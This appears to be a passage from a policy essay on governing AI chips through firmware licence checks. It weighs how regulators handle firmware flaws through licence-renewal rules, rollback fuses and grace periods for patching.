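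The effect of switching off a feature depends on what the feature does. Suppose owners get lighter export paperwork because their chips can prove where they are. If the location check loses its certificate, the regulator stops accepting its reports, and the owners go back to inspections and inventories. This is a moderate burden for honest owners, who press the vendor for a repair. Switching off works best in cases like this. A licence check, however, only restrains the owner. Switching it off would lift the restriction on every chip, and owners would have a reason to look for flaws that could get the check suspended.

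#### Tying the patch to the next licence

A gentler way to stop unpatched chips is to renew licences only for chips that attest to running firmware 5.2. If the chips run continuously and their renewal dates are spread evenly, an unpatched chip has an average of 45 days left on its licence. Honest owners lose almost nothing, because they install the patch.

Licence renewal has to require patched firmware rather than certified firmware. If the regulator renewed licences only for certified releases and L were six months, every licence would run out before 5.2 was certified. The whole fleet would stand idle for three to six months over a flaw that the vendor fixed in a week. A regulator that insisted on certified firmware would need licences that last longer than L, which would also let unpatched chips run longer.

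Owners who exploit the flaw never need to renew their licences, but the regulator can see when a chip stops requesting them. That chip is idle, scrapped or running without a licence, and the regulator can ask the owner which of these is true.

#### Rollback and the grace period

Once an owner installs firmware 5.2, rollback protection can permanently block 5.1. The regulator wants this because a cheater would go back to 5.1 to exploit its flaw. But 5.1 is also the only certified version, and if 5.2 makes servers crash, honest owners can't go back to 5.1 either. The vendor could reissue the old code as 5.3, but 5.3 would have the same flaw and would need its own revalidation.

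The vendor can let owners install firmware 5.2 at once but have the chip burn the fuse that blocks 5.1 only after a few weeks of normal running. This delay is sensible for a flaw in ordinary firmware. For a flaw in the licence check, the vendor should block 5.1 immediately, because an owner who went back to it during those weeks would never need to reinstall 5.2.

Owners also need a grace period before an unpatched chip loses anything. They may have to restart servers in the middle of long training runs, and large operators install firmware in stages in case it fails. Intel's default of 12 months seems too long when the owner may be the attacker, since each extra day gives the 1,000 dishonest chips another 24,000 chip-hours of unlimited use. Thirty days from the patch's release seems more reasonable, with a shorter period if people are already exploiting the flaw. Counting from the day of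 disclosure would leave owners less time to install the patch if the vendor was slow to release it.

If the flaw is in the silicon, a grace period only postpones the decision, and under EUCC an exploitable flaw without a remedy ends the certificate. The regulator could permit the chips only at sites it inspects, or refuse new licences so that the chips stop working as their current licences expire. Some owners would then lose expensive hardware through no fault of their own, so buyers of chips with a governance core should settle in the sales contract who pays for replacements.
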